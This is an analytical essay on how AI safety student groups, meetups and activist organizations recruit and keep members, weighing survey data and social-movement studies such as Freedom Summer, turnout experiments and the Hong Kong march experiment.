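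A bigger problem for studying retention is that the survey reached people who had stayed. Yixiong and Parv estimate that over 90 percent of the Georgia Tech group's organizers and engaged members had taken the introductory course. Someone who surveyed only those members might conclude that the course was excellent at keeping people, even though more than 80 percent of the students who took it didn't become engaged members.

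Bergal also collected personal accounts, and several mention friends. Adam Kaufman, who now works at the research organization Redwood Research, made most of his close friends in college through Harvard's reading group. He thinks he probably needed to be around people planning careers in AI safety before he would seriously consider one. Gabriel Wu says older students at Harvard made sure he applied for things. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance grants, thinks having people at Oxford who already thought about AI safety sped things up by perhaps six months.

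Brewer's account is the most useful of these because it includes a guess about what would have happened otherwise. Six months is a real effect, but much smaller than the difference between staying and leaving. Bergal chose these people because they are doing work Bergal considers valuable, so the accounts leave out anyone who made close friends in a reading group and then went into finance.

### Kairos and the push for new groups

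In 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its program for funding university groups and handed most of the AI safety groups to Kairos, a nonprofit founded the year before. Kairos combined that funding with its own mentoring program for organizers to form the Pathfinder Fellowship. Pathfinder funds groups and pairs student organizers with experienced ones, which creates ties between leaders on different campuses.

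Kairos (2026) reports that Pathfinder has grown from 15 organizers a semester to over 100, and that Coefficient Giving has given Kairos $50 million for the next two years. Kairos also used an AI agent to search for former participants of all its programs who have full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations. Staff checked each result, and the search found around 80 people. Holding such a job is a better measure of sustained engagement than attending a university group.

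But Kairos doesn't say how many people took part. One of its programs, SPAR, matches people with research mentors online and expected to accept well over 500 in its latest round, so the 80 may be a small share of all participants. Kairos believes its programs were mainly responsible for a large fraction of these careers, partly because many of the people had no contact with other AI safety programs. That lack of contact is reasonable evidence about who introduced them to the field, but weaker evidence that they wouldn't have entered it another way.

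Kairos is also funding an attempt to start more groups. Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, count groups at only 37 of the top 100 US universities. Their AI Safety Seeding Initiative asks people to refer any promising student they know at a university without a group. Staff then hold a short call with the student, help look for co-founders and prepare an application to Pathfinder. They may also do part of the organizing for some groups during the first term.

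Chin and Rodskog think founders hold back because organizing takes a lot of time and because it is scary to become "the AI safety person" on campus, usually alone. Finding a co-founder would help with both. They announced the initiative in July 2026, and the first groups were due to start that fall, so it is too early to know how many will last.

They also describe university groups as among the most reliable sources of AI safety talent, citing the 2023 survey. But the survey can't show how reliable the groups are, because it doesn't count those that produced no one.

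Even the number of existing groups is uncertain. Vanderbilt is on the initiative's list of universities without a group, but the undergraduates who offer to run events for other organizations say they founded one there. Their group may be newer than the list, or it may have stopped meeting. *Bryce Robertson's Shortform*, an undated post, reports over 100 in-person communities worldwide on the map at AISafety.com, a directory of the field. The directory's page *In-person AI safety communities*, updated in March 2026, also rates how active each one is. These ratings can help newcomers choose where to go, but they are little evidence of how long members stay.

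### LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten meetups

Meetup organizers know even less about who stays, since people can turn up without applying. The longest-running meetups grew up around LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and the blog Slate Star Codex, now Astral Codex Ten. Most of these groups discuss all sorts of things, but people worried about AI have long met each other there.

Slate Star Codex's *SSC Meetups Everywhere Retrospective* (2019) covers a worldwide round of meetups held that autumn, using reports from 81 organizers. In total 1,476 people came. At the 40 meetups with usable data, the number of new names on the mailing list equaled 77 percent of usual attendance. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, found this implausibly high as a forecast of growth and said he did not know how many of those people would come regularly.

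Other organizers' figures suggest that few newcomers would return. *SlateStarCodex Meetups Everywhere*, an analysis of an earlier round, found only two established groups that had reported on their next meeting, and those groups kept at best 17 percent of their newcomers. The Los Angeles organizer's *One-Year Anniversary Retrospective* reports that perhaps 15 to 20 percent of new people became regulars. If about one in six sign-ups came back, a group of 20 that collected 15 new names would gain two or three members.

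The Los Angeles organizer thought that friendship helped keep people coming. After the meetup restarted, people came mainly to spend time together rather than to discuss the week's topic, and many began to hold parties and travel together. But nearly all the new regulars lived close by, in a city where travel is slow. They also knew that enough people would be there, because the group met every Wednesday and the organizer never missed a meeting.

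Alexander visited many cities in 2019 and saw much stronger communities in those where members shared a house than in those with only a good meetup. Living together plausibly strengthens ties, but people seldom move in with other members of a discussion group unless they already like the group a great deal. Many attendees also told Alexander that they had come only because the announcement said they were welcome even if they felt awkward. Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026) has a similar message, and most of the meetups don't require people to register. Not requiring registration probably brings in more newcomers, but it leaves organizers without a list of names they could use to check who is still involved a year later.

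### Longer records from effective altruism

The closest thing to a long-term record of who stays comes from effective altruism. In 2018 Joey Savoie, a charity founder, reviewed 38 people he knew who had been involved about five years earlier. He divided them into those who had been devoting around half of their time or money to doing good and those who had been devoting around a tenth, and counted people as having drifted away if they no longer did so. More than half had drifted away, and drift was more common in the less committed group.

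The following year, Peter Hurford used the movement's own surveys to estimate departures, based on how many people who joined in a given year still appeared in later rounds. His figures suggested that most people stayed for at least four or five years. The two results disagree partly because they define leaving differently. Someone who stops giving money but still fills in the survey would count as a dropout only for Savoie, while a busy charity worker who ignores surveys would count as one only for Hurford.

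Savoie's sample was also small and drawn from his own acquaintances. People who fill in a survey about a movement are probably keener than those who don't. Neither estimate separates people with close friends in a local group from people who mostly read about effective altruism online. Even so, they suggest that a course that keeps 85 percent of its students for a couple of months could lose most of them within five years.

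### Graduation and moving to AI hubs

Student groups lose people however friendly they are, because students graduate. On a four-year degree, a group with equal numbers in each year would lose a quarter of its members every spring even if nobody lost interest. Master's students leave sooner. Yixiong and Parv advise recruiting first-year students, partly because they can help run the group for longer. They also want organizers to write down how everything works before leaving.

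Lucy and Josh had only a year before they graduated. They found successors, but it was hard, and they now recommend talking one-to-one with the most engaged members early. At Harvard, Wu became director after the previous organizers graduated, and later left to work at OpenAI.

Some students leave university before graduating. Kaufman took time off college to work at Redwood and has been there since. A University of Chicago organizer, commenting on the post by Yixiong and Parv, said that three students there had dropped out because they thought little time was left to influence AI. Kairos has also noticed more people leaving university for direct work. It used to expect its most promising participants to take one to three years to do something useful, and now expects five to nine months. If that is right, a group's best members may leave before they have trained anyone to replace them.

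Much AI safety work is in a few places, especially the San Francisco Bay Area, so a new job often means moving away. The person who leaves can make new friends in the field, but the local group loses the member who knew everyone. In late 2015 and early 2016, most core members of the Los Angeles meetup left to join the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization in Berkeley. Attendance fell to almost nothing for a long time. When the organizer restarted the meetup during one of Slate Star Codex's worldwide meetup rounds, many of the earlier members came back. By then the core members had known each other for three to five years, mostly from the meetup.

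## Studies comparing people who joined movements with people who did not

AI safety groups mostly have records of the people who turned up. To tell whether personal ties brought those people in, a researcher also needs data on similar people who did not join. Suppose 80 percent of a group's members had a friend in it before they joined. That would be little evidence that friends drew them in if 80 percent of the people who worried about AI but never joined also had a friend in the group.

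Sociologists have made such comparisons since the 1960s. They find a group of people who could all have taken part in a movement, record whom each person knew and what each believed, and compare those who took part with those who didn't. The comparison is most useful when the records date from before anyone took part, because campaigning also changes people's friends and opinions. These studies can show who joins, but generally not who is still involved two years later.

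### How activists say they were recruited

Scholars once thought that movements attracted isolated people. In *Beyond Structural Analysis*, McAdam (2001) recalls protesting against the Vietnam War and then being taught, in a 1971 abnormal psychology class, that such activism came from personal pathology and social disorganization.

In a 1980 article, *Social Networks and Social Movements*, David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson found that 82 percent of recruits to Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement then growing in the US, had joined through someone they already knew. For Hare Krishna the share was only a few percent, because its devotees recruited mostly strangers in public places. Snow and colleagues explained the difference by what each movement required of its members. Hare Krishna devotees usually lived together and gave up most of their outside relationships, so they had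 few friends left to invite, while Nichiren Shoshu members kept their jobs and homes. A local AI group whose members spend all their free time with one another could run out of people to invite in the same way.

These percentages describe only people who joined, a limitation McAdam criticizes in most research on recruitment. In such studies, researchers start with activists, find that they knew someone in the movement, and leave out people who also knew someone but did not join.

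Counting only the people who joined can exaggerate the importance of friends. Suppose 24 of the 30 members of Ruth's group in Leeds came through a friend and the other 6 came after picking up a leaflet. If members invited 400 friends and only 60 people took a leaflet, 6 percent of the invited friends joined, compared with 10 percent of the people who took a leaflet. An organizer would need to know how many friends said no, and groups seldom write that down.

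Surveys of the general public include people who never protested. Biggs (2016), in *How Protesting Depends on Peers*, cites an American survey in which people who had been asked to protest had eleven times the odds of doing so, enough to raise a 5 percent chance to about 37 percent. Biggs thinks this figure overstates the effect of being asked, because recruiters approach people they expect to agree, and people who refuse may forget they were asked.

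Walgrave and Wouters (2014), in *The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest*, describe wide agreement among scholars that participation spreads mainly through personal networks, with some help from organizations and the mass media. Questionnaires handed out at marches can't show whether this is right, because they reach only people who came. They can also confuse attending with friends and being recruited by them. If one person sees a march on Instagram and persuades two friends to come, all three arrive with friends, but friends recruited only two of them.

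### The Freedom Summer applicants

McAdam found a much better comparison group in the records of Freedom Summer. In 1964, civil rights organizations brought northern students, most of them white and well-off, to Mississippi to register Black voters and teach in improvised schools. According to the Publishers Weekly review of *Freedom Summer*, McAdam's 1988 book about the project, local segregationists murdered three participants within ten days. Dozens more were beaten and arrested.

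Applicants to Freedom Summer, the 1964 civil rights project in Mississippi, filled in a long form months before it began. In *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), McAdam used these forms to compare about 720 people who went with about 240 who were accepted but withdrew before the summer. The people who withdrew are a much closer comparison than a random sample of students would have been, because they had also heard about the project, wanted to go and applied. Since everyone filled in the form beforehand, the volunteers' experience in Mississippi couldn't have affected their answers.

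The form asked applicants why they wanted to take part. It also asked for the names of at least ten people who should receive news of their summer, so that the organizers could build public support for the project. McAdam checked these names against the other applications and lists of known activists. This gave him a record of close relationships that didn't depend on memory.

Nearly everyone who applied to the Freedom Summer project was strongly committed to civil rights, so belief hardly distinguished those who went from those who did not. Those who went belonged to more organizations, had done more civil rights work before, and had more and closer ties to other people who went. Close ties distinguished the two groups better than acquaintances did. *Freedom Summer* concludes that attitudes dispose people to act and social structures enable them to do so (quoted in the post *Activism and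 social linkages*).

Nearly everyone in both groups believed in the cause, so belief couldn't explain much of the difference between them. It may still have had a great deal to do with who applied in the first place, just as height matters a great deal for becoming a professional basketball player but much less for how well professionals play.

Biggs points out that three quarters of the applicants were already involved in the civil rights movement, so McAdam was mostly studying how people move from ordinary participation to an extreme commitment. For an AI group, the closer comparison would be between members who agree to lead a chapter and members who consider it and decline. His findings would be a less direct guide to why a stranger comes to a first meeting.

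The ties may also reflect some other trait that led people to take part. Two close friends who both went to Mississippi might have become friends because they were both unusually determined. McAdam could see applicants' stated motives and records of activism on the form, but Biggs notes that it lacked reliable information on some things that predict student protest, such as parents' social class and academic achievement.

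### Identity and opposition from family

McAdam returned to the same applications with Ronnelle Paulsen in *Specifying the Relationship Between Social Ties and Activism* (1993). They thought earlier work, including McAdam's own, had paid too much attention to whether a person knew an activist and too little to the person's other relationships. A student might have a roommate who was going to Mississippi and parents who were horrified at the idea. Applicants under 21 needed a parent's consent, so a parent could stop them from going no matter how many of their friends supported it.

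McAdam and Paulsen looked at how applicants described themselves, for example as Christians, teachers or socialists, and whether they belonged to an organization that supported that identity. A student who wrote about going out of Christian duty and was active in a church group would count as having both. After the researchers accounted for identity, neither belonging to an organization nor having a strong tie to another volunteer predicted participation by itself. Applicants were especially likely to go when they identified strongly with a role and had organizational or personal ties that reinforced it.

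McAdam and Paulsen concluded that recruitment depends on four conditions: someone asks the recruit to take part, the recruit sees the activity as fitting an identity that matters to them, the people who normally support that identity approve, and no one else the recruit cares about is strongly opposed. McAdam later added that recruitment is much more likely to succeed when a single close friend brings about most of these conditions.

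Ruth could meet some of these conditions and not others. She has already been asked, because Dan invited her to the library. She might see AI safety as an extension of her work as a pharmacist, which involves checking that powerful drugs are safe before people take them. She would probably keep going if her colleagues at the hospital admired her for it, but Dan's friendship might not be enough if they teased her about killer robots and her husband resented the lost evenings.

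This finding qualifies the case for relational organizing. An organizer who follows it would spend less time counting how many members each newcomer knows and more time finding out what the newcomer cares about and who at home or at work would object. One-to-one meetings are quite well suited to that. But McAdam and Paulsen only studied people who had already applied, so their results don't show that an organizer can create a strong identity in such a meeting.

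### How far belief matters

A survey of Black students in the South points to a larger role for belief. In early 1962, the political scientists Donald Matthews and James Prothro had interviewers ask students at thirty historically Black colleges about the sit-ins that had begun in 1960. *Who Joined the Sit-ins and Why* (Biggs, 2006) reanalyzed answers from 255 of these students. A quarter had taken part in the sit-ins. Of those participants, one in three had suffered insults, threats or assaults, and one in six had been arrested.

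Students with a bleak view of race relations before the sit-ins were more likely to join. An otherwise typical student who gave race relations the worst rating had an estimated 52 percent chance of protesting, compared with 26 percent for one who gave a middle rating. Students who thought the protests could work were also more likely to join. A student who believed that fewer than half of southern whites wanted strict segregation had a 55 percent chance of joining, compared with 35 percent for one who believed that most did. The optimists were mistaken, as about two thirds of southern whites favored strict segregation.

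The sample explains much of the difference from the Freedom Summer results. It included students who were fairly content or thought resistance was hopeless, who would never have applied to go to Mississippi. A study that covers a wider range of beliefs can more easily detect their effect on who joins. For AI safety groups, this suggests that friends can do little to involve someone who isn't worried, or who is worried but thinks nobody can stop the AI companies.

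Personal ties had mixed effects. Living in a dormitory made no detectable difference. A Baptist student who often went to church had a 45 percent chance of protesting, while an otherwise similar student who seldom went had a 73 percent chance. Most ministers weren't activists, although historians often describe Black churches as the base of the civil rights movement. Biggs suggests that a busy church life left students less time for protest or made them dislike confrontation. In cities with a church or minister tied to the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, Martin Luther King's organization, the chance of protesting was 45 percent, compared with 24 percent elsewhere. A close community can discourage protest as well as encourage it, depending on what its members think of the cause.

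The survey has a weakness that the Freedom Summer forms do not. Students answered it nearly two years after the first sit-ins, so some of their beliefs could have come from protesting. Biggs thinks this is unlikely for the two main results. The race relations question was about the situation five years earlier, and meeting hostile crowds would hardly have led protesters to see whites as friendlier.

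Students who had protested were far more likely to belong to the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, but many had probably joined after protesting. Membership in its southeastern college chapters fell 17 percent in 1959, then more than doubled in 1960, the year the sit-ins began. A 1962 survey finding that protesters tended to be members would therefore not show that membership had led them to protest.

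For *The Making of Pro-Life Activists* (2008), Ziad Munson interviewed anti-abortion activists in four American cities, along with people who opposed abortion but did nothing about it. By Munson's count, nearly half of the activists had been indifferent, undecided or in favor of abortion rights when they first became involved. A friend, relative or fellow churchgoer typically brought them to an event, often soon after a change such as moving to a new town or starting college. They formed firm views later, through what they heard and did with other activists.

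These interviews are probably the best evidence for inviting friends who aren't yet convinced, but they are retrospective. Activists may exaggerate their earlier doubts because stories of people changing their minds help promote the cause. The interviews also don't show how many lukewarm people went to one event with a friend and never returned, so a PauseAI member who brings five such friends to the pub might recruit one of them or none.

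Munson's subjects mostly took a small first step, such as going to a meeting, which many people would do before making up their minds about a cause. Few would risk their lives in Mississippi while still undecided. This may explain why belief came so late for Munson's subjects and so early for the Freedom Summer applicants.

### Joining without knowing anyone

For *Recruiting Strangers and Friends* (1995), James Jasper and Jane Poulsen surveyed animal rights and anti-nuclear protesters. Fewer of the animal rights protesters than the anti-nuclear protesters gave friends, family or earlier activism as reasons for taking part. They had often joined because of a moral shock, without a friend to bring them in. A moral shock is an event or piece of information, such as a photograph of a monkey in a laboratory, that disturbs someone so much that they look for a way to act.

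AI risk also produces shocks. A researcher's public warning on quitting a leading company could be one, and so could a book arguing that everyone will die. Reading such things, even alone, might be enough to send a person to PauseAI's website.

Recruitment by friends also can't explain where a movement's first members come from because, as McAdam says, nobody is yet in the movement to recruit them. Shocks and broadcast appeals may therefore matter most when a group is new, and friends may matter more once it has members who can invite others. That would fit PauseAI's beginnings online, though it can't be checked against the group's published figures.

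Jasper and Poulsen surveyed only protesters, so their study, like the percentages from Snow and colleagues, leaves out people who did not join. Millions of people have seen upsetting pictures of animals without going on to protest. The study shows that a movement can recruit many members without relying on friendship, but it does not show how likely a shock is to make someone join.

Knowing other people may matter more for an ongoing commitment than for a single protest. *A Month of Vegan Research*, an essay series by a sociologist, says, based on work by Elizabeth Cherry, that most people become vegan because they know other vegans. A vegan has to decide what to eat every day, often in front of other people, whereas a single protest takes an afternoon. Going to a local group every week requires a level of commitment somewhere between the two.

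### Separating influence from similarity

Worried people tend to have worried friends, so friends who attend a protest together might each have gone anyway. The best way to account for this without an experiment is to measure people's intentions before they meet.

Biggs's 2016 study compared American college students who protested in the late 1960s with those who did not. In the fall of 1967, a national survey asked arriving freshmen how likely they were to protest while at college. A second survey contacted many of the same students just before Christmas 1969. Biggs analyzed 11,355 of them at 171 colleges. By the second survey, 45 percent had protested, usually about the Vietnam War, race or the way their college was run.

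Students' own guesses about whether they would protest predicted their behavior better than anything else, though a quarter of those who had expected not to protest did so anyway. Biggs found that the expectations of other freshmen at the same college also predicted whether a student protested, even after accounting for the student's own guess and more than thirty other characteristics. A typical student had a 32 percent chance of protesting at a college where 15 percent of the other freshmen thought they might protest, and a 47 percent chance at a college where half thought so.

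Students who wanted to protest may have chosen radical colleges, so Biggs looked only at those who had expected not to protest and hadn't demonstrated in high school. Peers had an even larger effect on these students. Being at one of the most activist colleges rather than one of the quietest multiplied their odds of protesting by 2.5, which would raise a 20 percent chance to about 38 percent. Students who had left for another college showed no detectable effect from the peers they left behind. If the result only reflected which students chose which colleges, an effect of their original peers should still have appeared.

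The study also shows how much of an apparent network effect can come from selection. Levels of protest differed between colleges mainly because they admitted different students, and peer influence then widened the gap. Colleges with more students in dormitories had more protest, but the difference disappeared once Biggs accounted for who the students were. Having a chapter of Students for a Democratic Society, the leading radical student organization, made no detectable difference either. Students who had more close friends in high school were no more likely to protest, and what the people around them were inclined to do mattered more.

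Biggs could observe the mix of students at each college but not their friendships. Only 40 percent of those contacted for the second survey replied. Unmeasured differences between colleges could also explain some of the result. The period was unusual because young men faced being sent to Vietnam. Students also met the same classmates every day for years, which gave them far more time to influence one another than people have at a monthly AI meetup.

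Daily contact also helped people act together in a strike at Ohio State University. Marc Dixon and Vincent Roscigno found that service workers there were much more likely to strike when more people in their own work unit did. Biggs considers this the most convincing individual-level evidence of social influence on protest. The evidence is weaker when researchers ask people what their friends think. In a West German survey that questioned the same people twice, the attitudes of people close to a respondent had no effect on whether the respondent protested two years later.

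### Applying this to AI groups

McAdam's original article on Freedom Summer was explicitly about high-risk activism, which is one reason to be careful when AI campaigners cite it to explain who comes to a meeting. Volunteers in Mississippi risked their lives and had to pay their own way, while a new PauseAI member in Leeds risks little more than some embarrassment. A worried person needs less help from friends to try an activity that is safe and easy to find, so the effect of close ties could be smaller than it was in 1964.

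Munson's interviews suggest that personal ties can also be more useful when taking part is easy. If an event takes only an evening, someone with no firm opinion about AI may come just because of a friend. Such a person would never appear among applicants to a dangerous project. Friends could thus bring undecided people to easy events and also give committed people the courage to do something hard.

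Some AI activism is relatively hard. Members of Stop AI can face arrest for civil disobedience, and a PauseAI US leader is expected to give several hours a week. Activism can also seriously damage the reputation of someone who works at an AI company or hopes to. That risk depends heavily on relationships, because reputation is what colleagues, employers and relatives think of a person. A friend in the group may help, and so might a manager who doesn't mind the activism.

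PauseAI could run a small version of McAdam's study fairly cheaply. On its volunteer application form, it could ask people how worried they are, what campaigning they have done, whether they know anyone in a local group, and whether anyone close to them would object to their joining. Three months later, it could compare applicants who had attended a meeting with those who hadn't. It would also need to record which applicants had a group nearby and which had received a call, because those without a nearby group had no local meeting to attend.

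PauseAI could use a few months of applications to check whether knowing a member made a difference among people who were equally worried and equally experienced. Applicants with a friend in the group might still have been keener to begin with, and PauseAI could rule that out only by choosing at random who gets a personal invitation.

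## Field experiments on invitations from friends and on attending together

If a researcher chooses at random who gets an invitation, the tendency of worried people to have worried friends no longer biases the comparison. With enough people, the invited and uninvited groups will be roughly equal in how worried and outgoing they are and in how many have protested before. If more of the invited people then turn up, the invitation is probably the reason. McAdam and Biggs could adjust only for differences that appeared in their records, whereas random assignment also balances differences nobody thought to measure.

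### Counting everyone on the list

Suppose the members of Ruth's group in Leeds list 200 friends who might be interested in AI risk. A coordinator picks 100 of them at random and asks the members to invite them to a meeting, but the members invite only 40. Twelve of the 100 they were asked to invite come. Four of the other 100 hear about the meeting some other way and also come.

The intention-to-treat effect is the difference between the two complete lists, here 12 percent minus 4 percent, or 8 percentage points. It includes the 60 people whom members were meant to invite but didn't. Members chose which 40 friends to invite and probably started with those most likely to say yes, so looking only at those 40 would bring back the selection effect that the draw had removed.

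Dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the difference in contact rates gives an estimate of the effect of actually being invited. In Leeds that is 8 divided by 0.40, or 20 points. The calculation assumes that being on the list made no difference to people who never got an invitation, and that members invited nobody from the other list. If they had invited 10 people from it by mistake, the difference in contact rates would be only 30 points and the estimate would rise to about 27. An organizer deciding whether to run such a scheme will usually care more about the 8-point effect, because it accounts for members forgetting to invite people, which will happen next year too.

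### Getting friends to vote

Many of these experiments are about voting, partly because American election records show who voted, so researchers don't have to rely on people's memories. Green and McClellan (2020), in *Turnout Nation*, evaluated a nonpartisan program in parts of four US states before the local elections of November 2019. Its 43 volunteers, called captains, each listed about 20 friends, relatives, neighbors or other acquaintances. A random draw then selected about half of each captain's list, and the captain was supposed to get those people to vote and make no such effort with the others.

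Turnout was 32 percent in the group that captains did not contact. Being on a captain's list raised turnout by 13.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.2, so the true effect was probably between about 7 and 19 points. Green and McClellan describe this as the largest intention-to-treat effect from any turnout experiment in two decades. Text-message campaigns usually add less than half a point, and door-to-door canvassing less than three.

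Captains may have needed regular reminders themselves. In Ohio, an experienced organizer contacted them every couple of days, asked about each of their ten people by name, and sometimes felt this was badgering. The effect was 17.1 points in Ohio and 9.5 points at the other sites, where organizers checked in less often. The 7.6-point gap has a standard error of 6.5, so it could easily be due to chance, and Ohio may have differed in other ways. But if supervision did matter, the effect depended partly on the captain's relationship with the organizer as well as the captain's relationships with voters.

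The comparison group heard nothing from the captains, so the experiment doesn't show that a friend does better than an equally persistent stranger. But friends have a practical advantage because people answer their calls.

Most other experiments have found much smaller effects. *The impact of a relational contact* (Zucker, 2020) combined 15 American trials from 2008 to 2018 in which people contacted their friends about voting. Several of those trials are discussed here, along with Turnout Nation.

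| Program | People assigned to hear from a friend | Reported contact rate | Intention-to-treat effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLOR, 2008 | 42 | Apparently high | 22.6 |
| Turnout Nation, 2019 | 387 | Not reported | 13.2 |
| For Our Future Wisconsin, 2016 | 2,941 | 86% | 1.7 |
| ROC, 2018 | 12,378 | Not reported | 1.2 |
| Planned Parenthood, 2018 | 1,505 | About 50% | 0.9 |
| Win Justice, 2018 | 13,551 | Not reported | 0.3 |
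| Vote With Me, 2018 | 11.1 million | About 1% | −0.1 |

Differences in contact rates explain much of this variation. Vote With Me matched volunteers' phone contacts to voter records, gave each volunteer an average of 70 names, and hardly followed up. Only about 1 percent of those people heard from their friend, so the trial could not have detected any plausible effect of a message. Another problem in the Planned Parenthood trial was that about 10 percent of the comparison group heard from their friend anyway.

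Most programs didn't measure contact reliably, so Zucker had to assume a contact rate, which strongly affects the estimates. Win Justice's 0.3 points would mean 0.6 points per friend contacted if volunteers reached half of their lists, but 3 points if they reached a tenth. Across all the trials, Zucker's main estimates range from 1.2 to 5.0 points per contact, with 2.8 preferred. Zucker works for Vote Rev, a group that thinks campaigners undervalue this kind of program, so readers may want to favor the lower half of the range.

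The effect also depends on which friends volunteers contact. In Wisconsin, volunteers reached nearly everyone on their lists but raised turnout by only 1.7 points. Most of their friends were already very likely to vote, which left little room for an increase. Turnout Nation, by contrast, worked in local elections that many regular voters skip. Hardly any of a member's friends would come to a local AI group's meeting unprompted, so there is plenty of room to raise attendance, but many of them may have no interest in coming.

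The Citizen's *Can behavioral science get you to mobilize your friends to vote?*, an essay promoting vote tripling, suggests that volunteers don't follow through because they have too many friends to choose from, they forget, and the process is a nuisance. It reports that text reminders naming the three friends a person had promised to contact drew 73 percent more replies than general reminders. Helen, the organizer in Leeds, would probably do better to ask Ruth whether she has spoken to her brother-in-law than whether she has invited anyone.

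None of these trials can show whether people stay involved, because a friend's reminder only has to get them to the polls once.

### Asking students to volunteer for a campaign

Volunteering is closer to what local AI groups ask of people. Schwenzfeier and Settle, in *Social Network Influences on Political Campaign Volunteerism*, ran a small experiment with a college Young Democrats group in the two weeks before Virginia's November 2013 election for governor. Members named 75 friends on campus who were Democrats and able to volunteer but hadn't been to any of the group's events that semester. A random draw decided whether each student would be asked to volunteer by the friend who had named them or by a campaign worker they didn't know.

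Of the students assigned to be asked by a friend, 26.3 percent volunteered for at least one of up to 12 events, compared with 2.7 percent of those assigned to be asked by a stranger. These percentages imply about 10 of 38 students and 1 of 37. The gap is too large to be explained by chance, but its exact size is very uncertain because there were so few students.

Everyone in the experiment already had a friend in the Young Democrats, so having such a friend can't explain the difference. The invitations varied in both who asked and how. Friends could ask in whatever way felt natural, including face to face, while the campaign worker phoned and followed a script. Some of the difference may have come from meeting in person or from not using a script. Schwenzfeier and Settle let both vary because that is how recruitment usually works.

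They also surveyed 586 people on a Virginia congressional campaign's list of potential volunteers. Those with more friends on the campaign did more kinds of work and put in more hours. These friendships were not randomly assigned, and people who spend more hours in a campaign office have more chances to make friends there. The survey is therefore equally consistent with friendships keeping volunteers involved and with involvement leading to friendships.

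In the same survey, people the campaign itself had contacted in more ways were less likely to have volunteered. Schwenzfeier and Settle suspect that repeated official requests put people off. They doubt the alternative explanation, that campaigns keep contacting people who haven't said yes, because this campaign also kept calling its existing volunteers. The student experiment can't settle this because it had no group that went unasked. To find out whether its own calls annoy people, PauseAI could stop calling a few randomly chosen people for a month.

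### Calls and emails from an organization

Hahrie Han, whose work on civic associations PauseAI cites, tested whether an organization's own messages could create something like a relationship. In *The Organizational Roots of Political Activism* (2016), Han reports three field experiments and concludes that a "relational" setting made people more likely to sign petitions, recruit others and attend meetings. The study covered 3,750 members of an advocacy organization, according to 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023).

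Commons Library's *Hahrie Han on How Relationships Improve Mobilisation* describes two of the organization's email experiments. In one, it emailed people a petition, and those whose email mentioned a personal goal they had given in an earlier survey were almost three times as likely to sign as those who got the standard email. In the other, it asked new members to recruit three people, and those whose email mentioned that they were new were three times as likely to recruit someone. The practical effect depends on the starting rate, since tripling a rate of 1 percent would add only two people for every hundred emails.

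The remaining experiment is the most relevant to retention, because everyone in it had already been to one event. Callers invited them to another, but first asked some of them what they thought of the event, what feedback they had and what it had done for them. Of the people who had this conversation, 42 percent came to the next meeting, compared with 12.5 percent of those who got an ordinary invitation.

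The conversation resembles the one Helen had with Ruth over coffee, and almost any group could easily copy it. But it also gave people more of the caller's time. Thinking back over a good evening could make someone want to repeat it without making them feel any closer to the caller. Coming to a second meeting also doesn't mean someone will be active a year later. Commons Library worries that organizers might use these techniques as tricks to raise response rates without building any relationship. Someone who notices that may well stop answering.

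### Marching together in Hong Kong

In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021) followed students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology for a year. They thought theirs was the first experimental evidence on why people keep taking part in a political movement. They studied the marches for democratic rights held each 1 July, the anniversary of Hong Kong's return from Britain to China. The 2017 and 2018 marches were legal, peaceful and fairly small by local standards.

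The researchers had to get a random set of students to march, not just those who wanted to. Paying students to protest might have attracted unusual protesters. So in June 2017 they offered some students HK$350 (about US$45) to collect information for estimating the size of the crowd. The job took about five minutes, but students could do it only at the march.

Other students received a similar offer to help estimate crowding at metro stations the following weekend. They marched no more than students who got no offer, which suggests that money or gratitude toward the researchers did not make people more political.

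The researchers also varied how many classmates received the march offer. They sorted students into 98 groups, mostly by subject and year of study. The offer went to about three quarters of participating students in some groups, half in others, and one or none in the rest. The main results cover 849 students.

Only about 1 percent of students without the offer marched in 2017. The offer raised this by roughly 10 points. In 2018 there was no payment for anyone, yet students who had received the previous year's offer were still about 5 points more likely to march than those who hadn't, of whom 2.5 percent did. The average hides large differences between groups:

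| Students in the group who got the 2017 offer | Effect of the offer on marching in 2017 (points) | Effect on marching in 2018 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One | +13.3 | −3.3 |
| About half | +10.5 | +2.9 |
| About three quarters | +10.5 | +8.4 |

The money got students to go the first time, and having more classmates with the same offer made no clear difference. A year later, having more classmates with the offer made a large difference to whether students went again. The contrast between the top and bottom rows for 2018 is very unlikely to be chance, though the contrast between half and three quarters could be. The negative figure for students who got the offer alone might also be chance, or those students may have been bored among strangers and decided not to go again.

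In groups where many students had the offer, their classmates without it were no more likely than usual to march in 2018. If the 2017 marchers had come home enthusiastic and persuaded their friends to join, those classmates should have marched more too. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that going to the first march together was crucial.

They suggest that marching together created friendships. In July 2018 they asked students whether they had formed new or stronger friendships with politically active people since the 2017 march. About 6 percent of those without the offer said yes. The offer raised this share by 3.7 percentage points in groups where half the students had it and by 2.2 points where three quarters did. It lowered the share by 3.6 points among students who were the only ones in their group with the offer. Friendships therefore increased most where half the group had the offer,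 while marching increased most where three quarters did. The estimates are imprecise, so this difference may be due to chance. Students answered after the 2018 march, so some of the friendships may have begun there.

It may also be easier to go if someone is expecting to meet you at the station. Among students who said in June 2018 that they planned to march, those who had received the offer along with three quarters of their group were the most likely to go, and more than 40 percent of them did. Bursztyn and colleagues found no convincing evidence that political opinions explained the pattern, but they couldn't rule it out.

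All of these results call for caution because the groups were small. With 849 students in 98 groups, the average group had about nine. If three quarters of a group got the offer, that was about seven students, and roughly one in nine students with the offer marched. A typical group of this kind would have sent one student to the 2017 march, or nobody. Some groups must have sent two or three, and those may account for the result, but there can't have been many. Only about 38 of the 849 students marched in 2018, so a few people making different plans could have changed the estimates noticeably.

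Even so, this is stronger evidence on whether people stay involved than anything AI groups have published about themselves, because who went, and with how many classmates, was random. Noam Yuchtman, an economist who worked on the study, told the American Economic Association that organizers who want long-term commitment should work through social groups.

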